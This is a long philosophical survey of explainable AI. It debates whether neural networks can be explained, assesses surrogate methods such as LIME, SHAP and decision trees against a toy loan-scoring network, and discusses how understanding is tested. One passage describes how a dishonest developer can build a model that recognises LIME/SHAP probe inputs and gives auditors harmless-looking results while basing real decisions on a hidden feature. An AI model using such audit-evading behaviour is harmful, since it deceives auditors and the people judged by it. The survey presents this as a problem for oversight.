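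The example also raises the flagpole-and-shadow problem again. Given the network's equations, the score of 0.4 and the taxed income of 0.2, one can deduce that the stated income was 0.8, since the only other solution is negative. But the score does not explain why the applicant stated that income. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that such asymmetries are a problem for the older theories, and that James Woodward's theory, on which an explanation shows how the thing explained depends on what explains it, may handle them better. They don't adopt it because Woodward also wants explanations to be deep or satisfying, and they think these qualities should not affect whether something is explainable at all.

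The deductive theory by itself contains no order of dependence. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, adds one that fits networks well. A computer running the network must have the inputs before it can calculate the score, so in this sense the score depends on the inputs and not the reverse.

Now suppose that the network has a billion weights. A person doing one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to work through a single output. The deduction would still be valid, but the reader would learn less from it. In the small example, the reader can easily see that h2 contributed nothing and that h1 stands for the amount by which the stated income exceeds the taxed one. A billion-step calculation lists every step in the same way, whether or not it affects the output, so the reader could not tell which premises mattered or what the intermediate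 numbers stand for. Most importantly, the reader would not know which other applicants the network would reject for the same reason.

In one sense, the long deduction does contain the answer to that last question. Räz (2024) points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that information about everything a model does entails the answer to every question about a particular alternative. Anyone can put new figures into the general premises and calculate again. With a large network, though, each question needs a new calculation, and these calculations don't provide a short rule that would answer them all. Neither deduction explains why training produced these weights.

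Räz holds that an explanation must be grounded in facts and that people must be able to grasp it, at least after suitable scientific training. He therefore concludes that merely citing everything that led to an output, including the model's training and data, is not an explanation. The same reasoning would apply to citing a billion weights. The two requirements are in tension, which brings back the dilemma between accounts that are too complicated and accounts that are false.

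Erasmus and colleagues answer this kind of objection by appealing to recent work on understanding. De Regt, Strevens and Khalifa all hold that understanding requires an explanation and something further, which depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues argue from this that people can explain things they do not understand, but cannot understand things they cannot explain. Only the second claim follows from the premise that understanding requires an explanation, because someone could accept that premise and still think that every explanation must be graspable. To rule out that position, Erasmus and colleagues need the further claim that an explanation can exist when nobody is able to grasp it, which is the point in dispute.

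Erasmus and colleagues' usage still has the advantage of separating whether an account is true and complete from whether a particular reader can follow it, two questions that engineers often need to ask separately. But it leaves the problem of trust unsolved. Calling the list of weights an explanation does not help a doctor who cannot follow it to judge the breast-density program. There may be no trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but Erasmus and colleagues agree that there is still one between accuracy and understandability.

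### Interpretation as a second explanation

They therefore need an account of how people get from an explanation they can't follow to one they can, and they call this step interpretation. Interpreting means working from one explanation to produce another that is more understandable. Researchers only ever interpret explanations, so "interpreting a network" is shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves it. Since understandability depends on the reader, the same step can succeed for a radiologist and fail for her patient.

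An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation and partial if some part stays the same. Suppose an explanation of the breast-density program says that a variable *v* is relevant to the classification. Investigators then find that *v* measures how white the tissue looks on the mammogram and rewrite the explanation accordingly. This interpretation is total because it changes even the statement they wanted to explain. Replacing the lender's four equations with the short rule is partial because both versions explain the same rejection. One can also keep the premises and the conclusion and look for a shorter proof, which would help when a deduction depends on steps that only a computer has checked.

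An explanation is local or global only relative to another. The local one explains only a subset of what the global one explains. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs alone, the simpler function x can replace |x|. Similarly, for applicants whose stated income is the higher figure, the lender's network gives a score of exactly 1 − x1 + x2. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes why this works in general. Any network whose units replace negative sums with zero divides its possible inputs into regions, and inside each region a linear formula gives the output exactly. A large network may have a vast number of these regions, so the formula that explains one applicant's score may cover very few others.

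Interpreters can also replace a network with something that resembles it. If the replacement gives similar outputs by some measure, such as the average squared difference, the interpretation is approximative. If it has the same structure in another form, the interpretation is isomorphic. A decision tree can approximate any network as closely as an engineer wishes, but the trees that closely match useful networks tend to be so large that any gain in understanding disappears. Switching to an equivalent form can sometimes help because, as Erasmus and colleagues observe, a person may understand one of two equivalent things and not the other, just as she may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

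### Whether the theories agree about complexity

Erasmus and colleagues chose four theories of explanation and left out Kitcher's unificationist theory, which many philosophers take seriously. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts their thesis for those four but argues that it fails for Kitcher's.

Kitcher works with argument patterns, which are templates for deriving conclusions, with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation supply such templates. By filling in masses, positions and velocities, physicists can derive the paths of planets, the flight of a cannonball and the rise of the tides. A set of patterns unifies more, and so explains more, when

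- it yields conclusions about a wider range of phenomena,
- it contains fewer patterns, and
- the patterns are more stringent, meaning that the instructions restrict more tightly what may go into the blanks.

Stringency rules out unification by templates that are too permissive. For example, "All A are B, c is A, so c is B" fits arguments about anything only because it places hardly any restriction on them.

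Prasetya applies these measures to the breast-density program by treating each classification as an argument whose premises are the weights and the pixel values. The argument pattern is stringent, because only numbers that stand for pixels may fill its blanks, but it does badly on the other measures. Its conclusions are all about images of breast tissue, and it needs a separate premise for each of a huge number of weights. Prasetya rightly dismisses joining all the premises with "and" to make a single premise as a trick. So on Kitcher's theory complexity does reduce explanatory power, and Prasetya concludes that neural networks generally do not give unifying explanations.

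He adds that unificationists recognise an objective kind of understanding, which comes from organising beliefs efficiently. If they are right, Erasmus and colleagues cannot attribute every problem with complex explanations to readers' psychology.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) make two replies in *Interpretability and Unification*. They first argue that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. Kitcher wrote that "in a certain sense, all explanation is deductive", and Prasetya grants that complexity does not destroy deductive explanations.

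This reply gives up what made Kitcher's theory attractive, which was its use of unification to decide which deductions explain anything at all. On his theory, the derivation about hexed salt fails to explain because a set of patterns about salt in general covers the same cases with fewer patterns. The same reasoning excludes deriving the flagpole's height from its shadow. If derivations from less unifying sets also count as explanations, Kitcher can no longer exclude either one. Erasmus and Brunet may accept that, since Erasmus and colleagues accepted the hexed salt derivation as an explanation, but a unificationist would not.

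They also reply that unification is a property of whole theories, and that AI research has a fair amount of it. Engineers train very different networks by the same method, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The same design, ResNet-18, can be used both to sort pictures into more than 1,000 categories and to grade breast tissue. Methods of interpretation are also unifying, because approximating a network with a decision tree works for many networks.

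These examples mostly unify how researchers build and study networks, not the reasons for the networks' outputs. Two lenders might use the same design and training method, yet one network might reject applicants for a gap between two figures and the other for a low income. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) raises a similar doubt about the transformer, the design behind most language models. Researchers now use it for many kinds of task, but that does not make its behaviour explainable, although it may become so. Freeborn suspects a deeper lack of unity. He argues that trained networks often succeed through many fragments, each reliable in its own area, and seldom through a few reusable principles.

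Prasetya's conclusion is also conditional, since he says the program fails to unify unless someone finds a smaller set of principles from which the weights follow. The short rule for the lender's network replaces all the separate weights in accounting for its decisions, so it could satisfy even a strict unificationist. His argument therefore counts against current explanations of large networks but cannot show that better ones are impossible. Both sides accept his proposal to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable rather than whether they are.

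### Páez's charge that the thesis is trivial or false

Páez answered Erasmus and colleagues in 2024 with a more sweeping criticism. If an explanation is just the set of causes that produce an output, whether or not anyone can describe them, then networks trivially have explanations. If it is a true description of those causes, an "explanatory text", he thinks one is not always available.

The charge of triviality does not apply to Erasmus and colleagues. They had considered the view that explanations are the causes themselves and rejected it because it would make the thesis true but irrelevant. They say they mean explanatory texts, so the thesis depends on whether people can give true descriptions of what produces a network's outputs. Páez offers several reasons why they cannot.

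Hempel did not count a statement as a law if it only summarises a finite number of particular facts. Páez says a trained network is a collection of such facts about weights, and that it serves one purpose. He is right about the weights. "The weight from x1 to h1 is 1" is a particular fact about one network, so Erasmus and colleagues were wrong to use it as a law.

The deduction avoids that mistake if the weights join the inputs among the particular circumstances and the general premise is that every unit of this type outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. This premise holds for any such network and does not refer to any particular lender. But engineers chose this rule, and Hempel was thinking of laws of nature, so the explanation looks more like mathematics than like the explanation of the gas cylinder. Páez has shown that the label "nomological" fits badly, but he has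 not shown that any premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow.

He also argues that no single law-like statement could relate inputs to outputs, because in a non-linear system the effect of one input depends on the others. The lender's network is a counterexample, because one statement, y = 1 − |x1 − x2|, covers every applicant even though the effect of x1 changes sign from one applicant to another, as LIME's formulas showed. For a large network, the obstacle is how long such a statement would be.

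Páez has a stronger case against the use of Hempel's statistical theory. Hempel wanted to explain individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use the theory to explain a program's accuracy. To say that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise the next cat only repeats that it is reliable. Nor do they say how facts about training could serve as statistical laws. Their own figures suggest another difficulty, because the program agreed with experts on 77 per cent of test images and 90 per cent of images in the hospital. Its training was the same in both cases, so the training cannot account for the difference.

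Training data can help explain accuracy. Buijsman describes face-recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Investigators traced the gap to training sets of mainly lighter-skinned faces, and making the sets more representative reduced it considerably. This is a good explanation, but it works by showing what would have happened with different data, as Woodward's theory requires, rather than by using a statistical law in Hempel's sense.

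In discussing the statistical theory, Páez also remarks that a trained model does not behave stochastically, which weakens his 2019 argument from randomness.

Páez writes that nobody can verify a model's weights because there is no direct access to the layers between input and output. He concedes that a true description of the model exists, but says it is forever inaccessible to people. He places it in what Karl Popper called World 3, the realm of ideas and theories considered apart from anyone's mind.

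This is incorrect for anyone who has the network, because they can print any weight or intermediate value. The premise does hold for people who have only the outputs, though their obstacle is secrecy. The rejected applicant is usually in that position, and so are customers of companies that let them use a model without releasing its weights.

Páez also claims, much more plausibly, that even someone who could see all the weights would often not know how to relate them to the original inputs. This is true of large networks, but it does not show that a true description is missing.

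A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights. Large networks usually are not identifiable, so many different settings can fit the same data. Páez infers that nobody can tell which of many equivalent models produced an output.

The lender's network shows both what is right about this and what is wrong. Suppose that an engineer doubles the weights leading into h1 and halves the weight leading out of it:

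h1 = max(0, 2x1 − 2x2)

y = 1 − h1/2 − h2

The applicant with 0.8 and 0.2 now has h1 = 1.2 instead of 0.6, but the score is still 0.4, and every other applicant's score is also unchanged. An outsider therefore can't tell whether h1 is 0.6 or 1.2, however much data they have about applicants and scores. Non-identifiability limits what people can infer about weights from data, but the lender has the weights and doesn't need to infer them.

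A related worry remains for those who have the weights. Researchers who study the insides of networks want to describe the computation in terms that people recognise, and several such descriptions may fit one network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges them to consider whether to expect a unique description and to state the practical goals their explanations serve. In the lender's case, one person may say that the network measures the gap between two incomes, and another that it subtracts the lower income from the higher, and both would be right. Researchers would then have to choose between true accounts, but Páez needs the stronger conclusion that there is no true account to give.

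In Salmon's theory of causation, marks are physical changes, whereas units in a network exchange numbers. Páez argues that a network is a mathematical structure, so nothing in it causes anything, and causal descriptions of its "signals" and "neurons" are only analogies.

Buijsman agrees that Salmon's theory does not apply directly to the network as a mathematical object, because an abstract object, strictly speaking, has no causes in it. He treats a machine-learning system as a kind of software, and software as an abstract specification that many computers can run. But each time a computer runs the specification, a chain of physical causes leads from the input to the output. As long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works, what people learn by altering a run is also true of the abstract network.

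The rejected applicant is concerned with the physical run of the lender's program. If an engineer interrupts that run and sets h1 to zero, the score for 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 1 and the program approves the loan. The change persists through the later steps, as a mark should. Páez replies that nobody could match events in the circuits to operations in the network, citing Juan Durán's point that each run uses different physical parts of the computer. But the engineer's software found the right place in memory to set h1 to zero. Biologists also describe the mechanism of protein synthesis even though no two rounds involve the same molecules. So the premise is true of the network as a function but false of the program that rejected the applicant.

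Páez asks why Erasmus and colleagues did not use a theory such as Woodward's, which requires neither physical laws nor mechanisms. Buijsman's version of it would have served them better than Salmon's theory, because it requires only that the output would have been different if an input or an internal value had been different, and anyone with the weights can check that.

Páez also objects that the four theories explain single events and so cannot provide a global explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim did admit that they had no solution for explaining laws. But the four equations in the lender's network entail the short rule about all applicants, so a general fact can be deduced in this case. Páez quotes Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of a model must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. The short rule, however, is completely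 faithful to the network's decisions and much simpler than the network. Research has to settle whether large networks have such rules.

### How much the two sides agree on

The premises about access and identifiability do not hold for anyone who has the weights, and the point about causes does not hold for any actual run of the program. Páez is still right that people who can see every weight may be unable to make sense of them. Erasmus and colleagues would call this an explanation that nobody understands. Páez would say that there is no explanation and that researchers should pursue understanding by other means. He judges understanding by how successfully people use a system.

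Both sides therefore see understanding as the difficult part, and both expect the difficulty to vary with the audience. They also recommend some of the same tools. Erasmus and colleagues classify decision trees and local linear formulas as ways of interpreting an explanation. Páez values simple surrogate models as ways of understanding a system, though he has less faith in local methods.

They differ over what these tools produce. Erasmus and colleagues say that interpretation turns one explanation into another, and they also require an explanation to map accurately onto the world. Approximative interpretation cannot easily satisfy both demands. The surrogate rule from earlier, "reject only if one input is above 0.75 and the other below 0.25", correctly predicts rejection for 0.8 and 0.2. But it is false as a claim about the lender's network, and on Hempel's theory a deduction from a false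 law is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues could relax the truth requirement for interpreted explanations, but that requirement was their reason for calling the full list of weights an explanation. Or they could say that the surrogate only helps people towards understanding and explains nothing itself, which is very close to Páez's view.

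## Whether simplified, partly false models give understanding (2019–2026)

The surrogate rule for the lender's network approves some applicants whom the network rejects. Páez thinks that such inaccurate rules can still help people understand a model. Others think these rules do harm by replacing the reasons for a decision with a story about it.

### The charge of rationalisation

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known version of this complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She claims that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". The lender's network is an exception because it has a short, exact rule, but nobody has such a rule for the models she has in mind. If a surrogate agrees with one of those models 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin argues that someone who can't tell which tenth has no good reason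 to trust the explanations or the black box.

Rudin would not be satisfied even if a simplified model's outputs perfectly matched the original's. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether the police will arrest a person again after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect in their model, and accused COMPAS of relying on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate a program that doesn't. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions". The name fits ProPublica's model, which shows a trend in the scores that may matter a great deal to defendants but doesn't show what COMPAS computes.

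Boris Babic and three co-authors made a similar criticism of explainable AI in medicine in 2021. They called the advantage of post hoc methods "fool's gold" and said the methods leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works.

The philosopher Will Fleisher set out the charge as an argument in 2022 so that he could answer it:

1. XAI explanations consist of models that compute a different function from the original model.
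2. These models are imperfectly faithful, so they sometimes give a different output from the original.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that XAI explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is weaker than what Babic and his co-authors claimed, since it allows for a little real understanding. Fleisher chose it because it is easier to defend and would still show that the methods fail to serve their purpose. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

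Fleisher's reply depends on defining the field's terms through understanding. A model is *interpretable*, or *transparent*, for a person if and only if that person can understand it well enough. It is *explainable* to a person if and only if it comes with an XAI method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision. Fleisher holds that to understand why something is so, it is enough to accept an explanation of it and be able to use the explanation's information about causal patterns. Krishnan had complained that defining "interpretable" as "understandable" is uninformative. Fleisher at least says what "understandable" means, although much then depends on how much inaccuracy an explanation can contain.

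### How LIME produces an explanation

Fleisher's test case is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. Suppose that a network has labelled a photograph of a husky "wolf". LIME then goes through these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many new versions of the photograph by greying out a random selection of patches. It records each version as a list z′ with a 1 for every patch that remains and a 0 for every grey one.
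3. It runs the network on each version z and records f(z), the probability the network gives to "wolf".
4. It gives each version a weight, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures how far the version is from the original photograph x. The number σ, which the engineer sets, determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.
5. It selects at most K patches and finds the linear formula g that makes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² over all versions as small as possible.

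The user sees the patches that raise the probability of "wolf", with everything else greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions of the input to explain one prediction of a fairly large conventional model, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. The patches LIME highlighted for a misclassified husky were mostly snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME's formula was a false description of the network's calculation, but what people learned from it was true. Snow is easy to see and name, but Ribeiro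 and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint.

LIME's explanation of the lender's network depends heavily on σ. For the applicant with a stated income of 0.9 and a taxed income of 0.2, a small σ gives weight only to very similar applications, and LIME finds the exact local formula, 1 − x1 + x2. If the engineer instead samples evenly from all possible applications and sets σ so high that they all count equally, the best linear formula is the constant 2/3. Both incomes get a weight of zero, because raising either one lowers the score as often as it raises it. A user would conclude that neither income matters, although the score depends only on the two incomes. As a safeguard, Ribeiro and colleagues' method can estimate and report how well its formula fits the samples, but the user has to see the estimate and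 know what it means.

### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher compares LIME's formulas to the ideal gas law. The law computes pressure as if molecules exerted no forces on one another, and it gives wrong answers at high pressure. So it has both features in the third premise, but students who learn it understand gases better.

He argues that LIME has three benefits of idealization. The most obvious is simplicity, since a person could work out a LIME formula with pen and paper. Another is what he calls flagging, where setting something to zero in a model signals that it makes no difference. The gas law does this with the forces between molecules, and LIME does it by greying out patches.

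The remaining benefit is focus on one causal pattern among many. Fleisher's example is vampire bats, which must feed every night. A bat that has fed will give blood to one that has not, and biologists explain how this habit could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game between two players. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which leaves out factors that affect real bats so that biologists can see the long-term advantage of sharing. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an input and concentrates on small ones, which Fleisher thinks are more useful to someone who wants a different decision next time.

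The last two benefits interfere with each other. When a physicist sets the forces between molecules to zero, her colleagues know that the forces make little difference at low pressure. But a zero in a LIME formula may mean either that a patch makes no difference, or that it does but was left out because the list is limited to K patches. The second kind of zero is also legitimate, because it keeps the explanation focused, but the user cannot tell the two apart and will naturally take both to mean "irrelevant".

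Fleisher also considers the worry that LIME's formulas may be just-so stories. He replies that scientists, too, can understand bats, particles and the climate only through imperfect models, and that we should judge XAI models as we judge scientific ones, by how well they fit the evidence and make predictions. Engineers have one advantage, because they can run the network on any input, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. Fleisher admits that many current uses of XAI methods may not meet this standard, and claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from doing so.

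### A false rule for the lender's network

The small network shows exactly what a false surrogate gets wrong. If applicants are spread evenly over all possible pairs of figures, the network rejects 25 per cent of them. The surrogate rejects only those with one figure above 0.75 and the other below 0.25. These applicants fill two squares with sides of 0.25, so they make up 2 × 0.0625, or 12.5 per cent, of the total. Their two figures always differ by more than 0.5, so the network rejects them too. The surrogate therefore misses half of the network's rejections and agrees with the network on 87.5 per cent of inputs.

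That figure sounds better than it is, since a rule that approved everybody would agree with the network 75 per cent of the time. Other simple rules behave differently:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Share of the network's rejections it predicts | Share of its predicted rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 75% | 0% | none predicted |
| Reject if one figure is above 0.75 and the other below 0.25 | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |
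| Reject if one figure is above 2/3 and the other below 1/3 | 91.7% | 78% | 12.5% |
| Reject if the stated income exceeds the taxed income by 0.5 or more | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |

Whether an error is harmless depends on how someone uses the rule. A loan broker who uses the original surrogate, with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25, to warn clients that the network will reject them will never give a false warning. If the broker also uses it to reassure clients, the network will reject one in seven of those reassured. The rule with thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 has the highest fidelity of any rule of its kind, but it is worse for warnings, because it predicts rejection for an applicant with 0.7 and 0.3, whom the network approves.

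Fidelity is also an average over everyone, while the people who ask for explanations are mostly those the network rejected. For them, the original surrogate gives the right output only half the time. Even a right output doesn't guarantee good advice. The surrogate correctly rejects the applicant with 0.9 and 0.2, but it implies that a taxed income of 0.25 would have been enough. With 0.25, the network would still give her a score of 0.35 and reject her, since she needs more than 0.4.

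Part of the rule is true. Everyone with one figure above 0.75 and the other below 0.25 is rejected, and the rule is false only because it adds that nobody else is. Researchers in formal XAI look for statements like the true part. Mattioli and colleagues contrast formal methods, which use logic to provide guarantees, with popular surrogate methods, which often lack them. A formal method may look for an abductive explanation, a minimal set of conditions on the input that is enough to fix the output. If the stated income is above 0.75 and the taxed income is below 0.25, rejection is certain, and dropping either condition removes the certainty. Such a statement cannot mislead in the way the surrogate does, but it covers fewer people, and for an input with thousands of features even a minimal set may be too long to read.

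The rest of the rule is hard to defend as an idealization in Strevens's sense, because he allows a model to distort only what makes no difference. Physicists know that the gas law leaves out something unimportant at low pressure, because adding terms for the forces between molecules changes almost nothing there. The surrogate leaves out the size of the gap, which is the only thing that makes a difference to the network's decisions.

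### Disagreement and manipulation

Two rules in the table both have 87.5 per cent fidelity but still conflict. The network rejects an applicant with a stated income of 0.2 and a taxed income of 0.9. The rule with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 predicts this, but the rule about stated income exceeding taxed income does not. An auditor who had only the second rule would think the network penalises people for overstating their income but never for understating it.

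Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this kind of conflict the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84 per cent said they met it in their day-to-day work. Two runs of LIME can also give different explanations because it picks its samples at random, as *LIMEtree* (2020) points out, and reusing the same random numbers gives only an "illusion of stability". Ribeiro and colleagues had thought LIME fairly robust to this kind of noise.

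Some of these disagreements are harmless. LIME and SHAP gave the taxed income opposite signs for our applicant only because they measure different things. But if two surrogates predict different outputs for the same person, at least one of them is wrong. Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, counts disagreement among the biggest problems for XAI methods.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. This may be useful to engineers, but it changes the network and does not show which method was right about the original one. Methods can also agree because they share a fault.

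Developers can deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this with a program that detects the artificial inputs and produces harmless-looking results for them, while basing its decisions about real people on a feature the developer wants to hide. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) describes how a deceiver can also alter a few of an honest model's decisions or falsify the explanations themselves.

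A surrogate's good record on test inputs is weaker evidence when the party being audited controls the model, because that party could make the model match the surrogate on those inputs. The ideal gas law doesn't face this problem, since gases don't change their behavior to mislead whoever is testing them. An auditor can reduce the problem by testing the model on real applications, or by examining its weights where the company allows it.

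### Sullivan's criteria

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs* (Separating Idealizations from Deceptive Explanations), agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not condemn a method, but she thinks he showed only that LIME aims at idealization. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch public health institute used in 2021. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This shortcut put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

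Her framework is a test of whether four things fit together: the purpose of the explanation, the kind of idealization and its justification, the standards it must meet and the tests for them, and how users receive it. An idealization can fail at any of these points. For example, even a mathematically sound one can mislead a rejected applicant who does not know its limits.

Sullivan takes Strevens's view of idealization as a working assumption and derives three possible tests from it:

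- *Map*: the simplified model gives the same output as the black box for every input.
- *Elimination*: if the simplified model treats some features as irrelevant, removing any of them from the input leaves the black box's output unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other tests succeeds with more than some chosen probability.

LIME and SHAP fail *map*. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time. She suspects that even a threshold of 80 per cent in *prob* is too low for claims about what caused a decision, though it may be acceptable for finding faults in a model. She knew of no experiment that tests *elimination*, but thinks the success of attacks like Slack's suggests that the methods would not reliably pass it.

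The lender's surrogate supports her suggestion that a method may need to pass both *map* and *elimination*. It passes *elimination* because it treats neither income as irrelevant, yet it gives the wrong output for one applicant in eight. A method that identified only our applicant's stated income as relevant would fail *elimination*, because replacing her tax figure of 0.2 with the average of 0.5 shrinks the gap to 0.4, and the network then approves her. Someone still has to choose what replaces a removed feature, as with the grey and blurred pixels that Mittelstadt and colleagues discussed.

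Sullivan also applies her framework to counterfactual methods. Their supporters say that the statements these methods produce cannot be false because they come from the model itself. She answers that the methods still choose a few alternatives from a great many, and that the choice has to suit the purpose. Leaving out features that a loan applicant cannot change makes sense if she wants to know what to do, but if she wants to know why the lender rejected her, it could hide that the main reason was her sex. She would then be deceived about the reason even though each statement was true.

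As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several simplified models together, as chemists use two incompatible theories of the chemical bond. An attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, for example, so a combination is harder to fool. She warns that researchers would need a way to combine conflicting results, and the method chosen makes a large difference for the two surrogates with 87.5 per cent fidelity. Predicting rejection whenever either rule does raises fidelity to 93.75 per cent, whereas predicting it only when both do lowers it to 81.25 per cent. Someone who knows that neither rule ever predicts a false rejection can see that the first policy is better, but anyone else would have to test both against the network. Sullivan adds that several explanations at once may confuse ordinary users, so this remedy may suit only engineers who are checking a model.

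### Páez on toy surrogate models

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, doubts that toy surrogates are idealizations of any familiar kind. Toy surrogates are short lists of rules and small decision trees that imitate a whole model and that lay people can follow. Physicists make some simplifications because they cannot yet solve the full equations, and they expect to remove them later. Nobody expects to do this with a toy surrogate, because restoring all the detail would bring back the opaque model. Strevens requires an idealization to isolate the true difference-makers, but a toy surrogate does not, because many surrogates with different features may imitate a model equally well. Computer scientists call this the Rashomon effect.

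Páez concludes that a surrogate's value cannot come only from its similarity to the original model. He treats a toy surrogate as a tool, valuable because it helps particular people use the model successfully and reason about what it would do. This gives them objectual understanding of the model, which he thinks does not require truth. He still holds that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the model, and he thinks a decision tree provides this because each branch shows what the tree predicts for different inputs.

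Páez's claim that surrogates have no "ground truth" goes too far, since they can be checked against the model they imitate. Both surrogates have 87.5 per cent fidelity, but running the network with a stated income of 0.2 and a taxed income of 0.9 shows that one of them is wrong about that person. More specific tests can often distinguish surrogates that are equally accurate on average. Páez's own standard of successful use requires such tests, because an applicant who relies on the surrogate, raises her taxed income to 0.25 and applies again will be rejected.

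His examples also support Rudin's position more than his own. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In a study of 165,000 cases, a rule that used only a defendant's age and record of missed court dates did as well as an opaque model with 64 features. Another is a list of rules for predicting strokes, which performed about as well as some more complex models trained on the same data. Both sets of rules were learned from data about people, not by imitating an opaque model, so they could replace one, as Rudin recommends. Her own example is a set of three rules about age and past crimes that she says predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

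Páez's remaining example is the only one that is clearly a surrogate, a decision tree extracted from an opaque model that predicts the risk of diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the model, which was a reason to keep the model and use the tree to understand it. Páez thinks that patients benefit most, because they can see how lower cholesterol combined with less smoking would change the prediction. This helps them understand the model, but Páez grants that such a tree does not supply the causal knowledge needed to tell whether those changes would also lower their risk of diabetes.

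### Usefulness and deception in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards judging explanations by what people do with them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much an explanation could improve a decision beyond what people manage without it. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations reliably helped people recognise fake hotel reviews, but added almost nothing to what people already had when they judged the sentiment of a text. On this approach, an error in a surrogate matters to the extent that it makes a decision worse, which fits the loan broker example.

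*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of programs that detect fake reviews, found that explanations reporting the model's internals could strike people as arbitrary, while those that followed human ways of explaining seemed useful and persuasive but were only loosely connected to what the model did. The study questions the assumption that an explanation is good only to the extent that it reflects the causes inside a model.

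However, persuasiveness is a poor substitute for that assumption. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people too readily trust explanations that follow the field's own advice on good design, and they show in an experiment how this advice can produce deceptive explanations. Tekkesinoglu (2026) adds in *When Explanations Deceive* that technical limits, human biases and an organisation's priorities can combine to produce deception without anyone acting maliciously.

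Fleisher does not defend every use of simplified models either. He holds that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a decision may have a right to know the moral reasons for it, and that these must be true. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, her low income must have led to the rejection. A surrogate may therefore give an auditor a useful picture of the lender's network and still be the wrong explanation to send to the applicant with 0.9 and 0.3, whom the surrogate would have approved.

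## How to test whether someone understands a model (2020–2026)

A lender may believe that a short rule has made its network understandable to an auditor or a rejected applicant. Whether it has depends on who reads the rule. The lender could ask readers whether they understand, but Trout warned that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore look at what readers can do.

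### Understanding as successful use

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski proposed such a standard in 2015. On their view, a person understands something if she can draw correct what-if inferences about it. She can say what would have happened had things been different, what would happen after a change, and how to bring about a result she wants. Ylikoski had argued in 2009 that we judge people's understanding by how well they perform, without guessing at what is in their heads. One auditor may picture the lender's network as a ruler that measures the gap between two incomes, and another as a square of all possible applicants with a diagonal band of approvals. If both answer every question about the network correctly, they understand it equally well.

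In the second half of *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), Páez combines this idea with de Regt's view of understanding as a skill. He calls understanding a "success concept", meaning that people understand a system when they can successfully use what they know about it. They can use that knowledge to answer what-if questions, but also to repair the system, improve it, profit from it or game it, so an applicant who reliably tricks the lender's network shows that she understands something about it. Páez doesn't think one benchmark could cover all these uses, because success depends on the person and the setting.

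Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require the inferences to be correct, so they hold that understanding is factive. Páez disagrees, partly because many statements about what would have happened can't be checked, since they rest on a theory or causal model that nobody can finally confirm. This worry is reasonable for statements about the climate but weak for statements about a network. Anyone who can run the lender's network can check that the applicant with 0.9 and 0.2 would have been approved, with a score of 0.55, if her taxed income had been 0.45. Correctness is therefore a fair standard for what-if inferences about a model, even if it isn't for inferences about other things.

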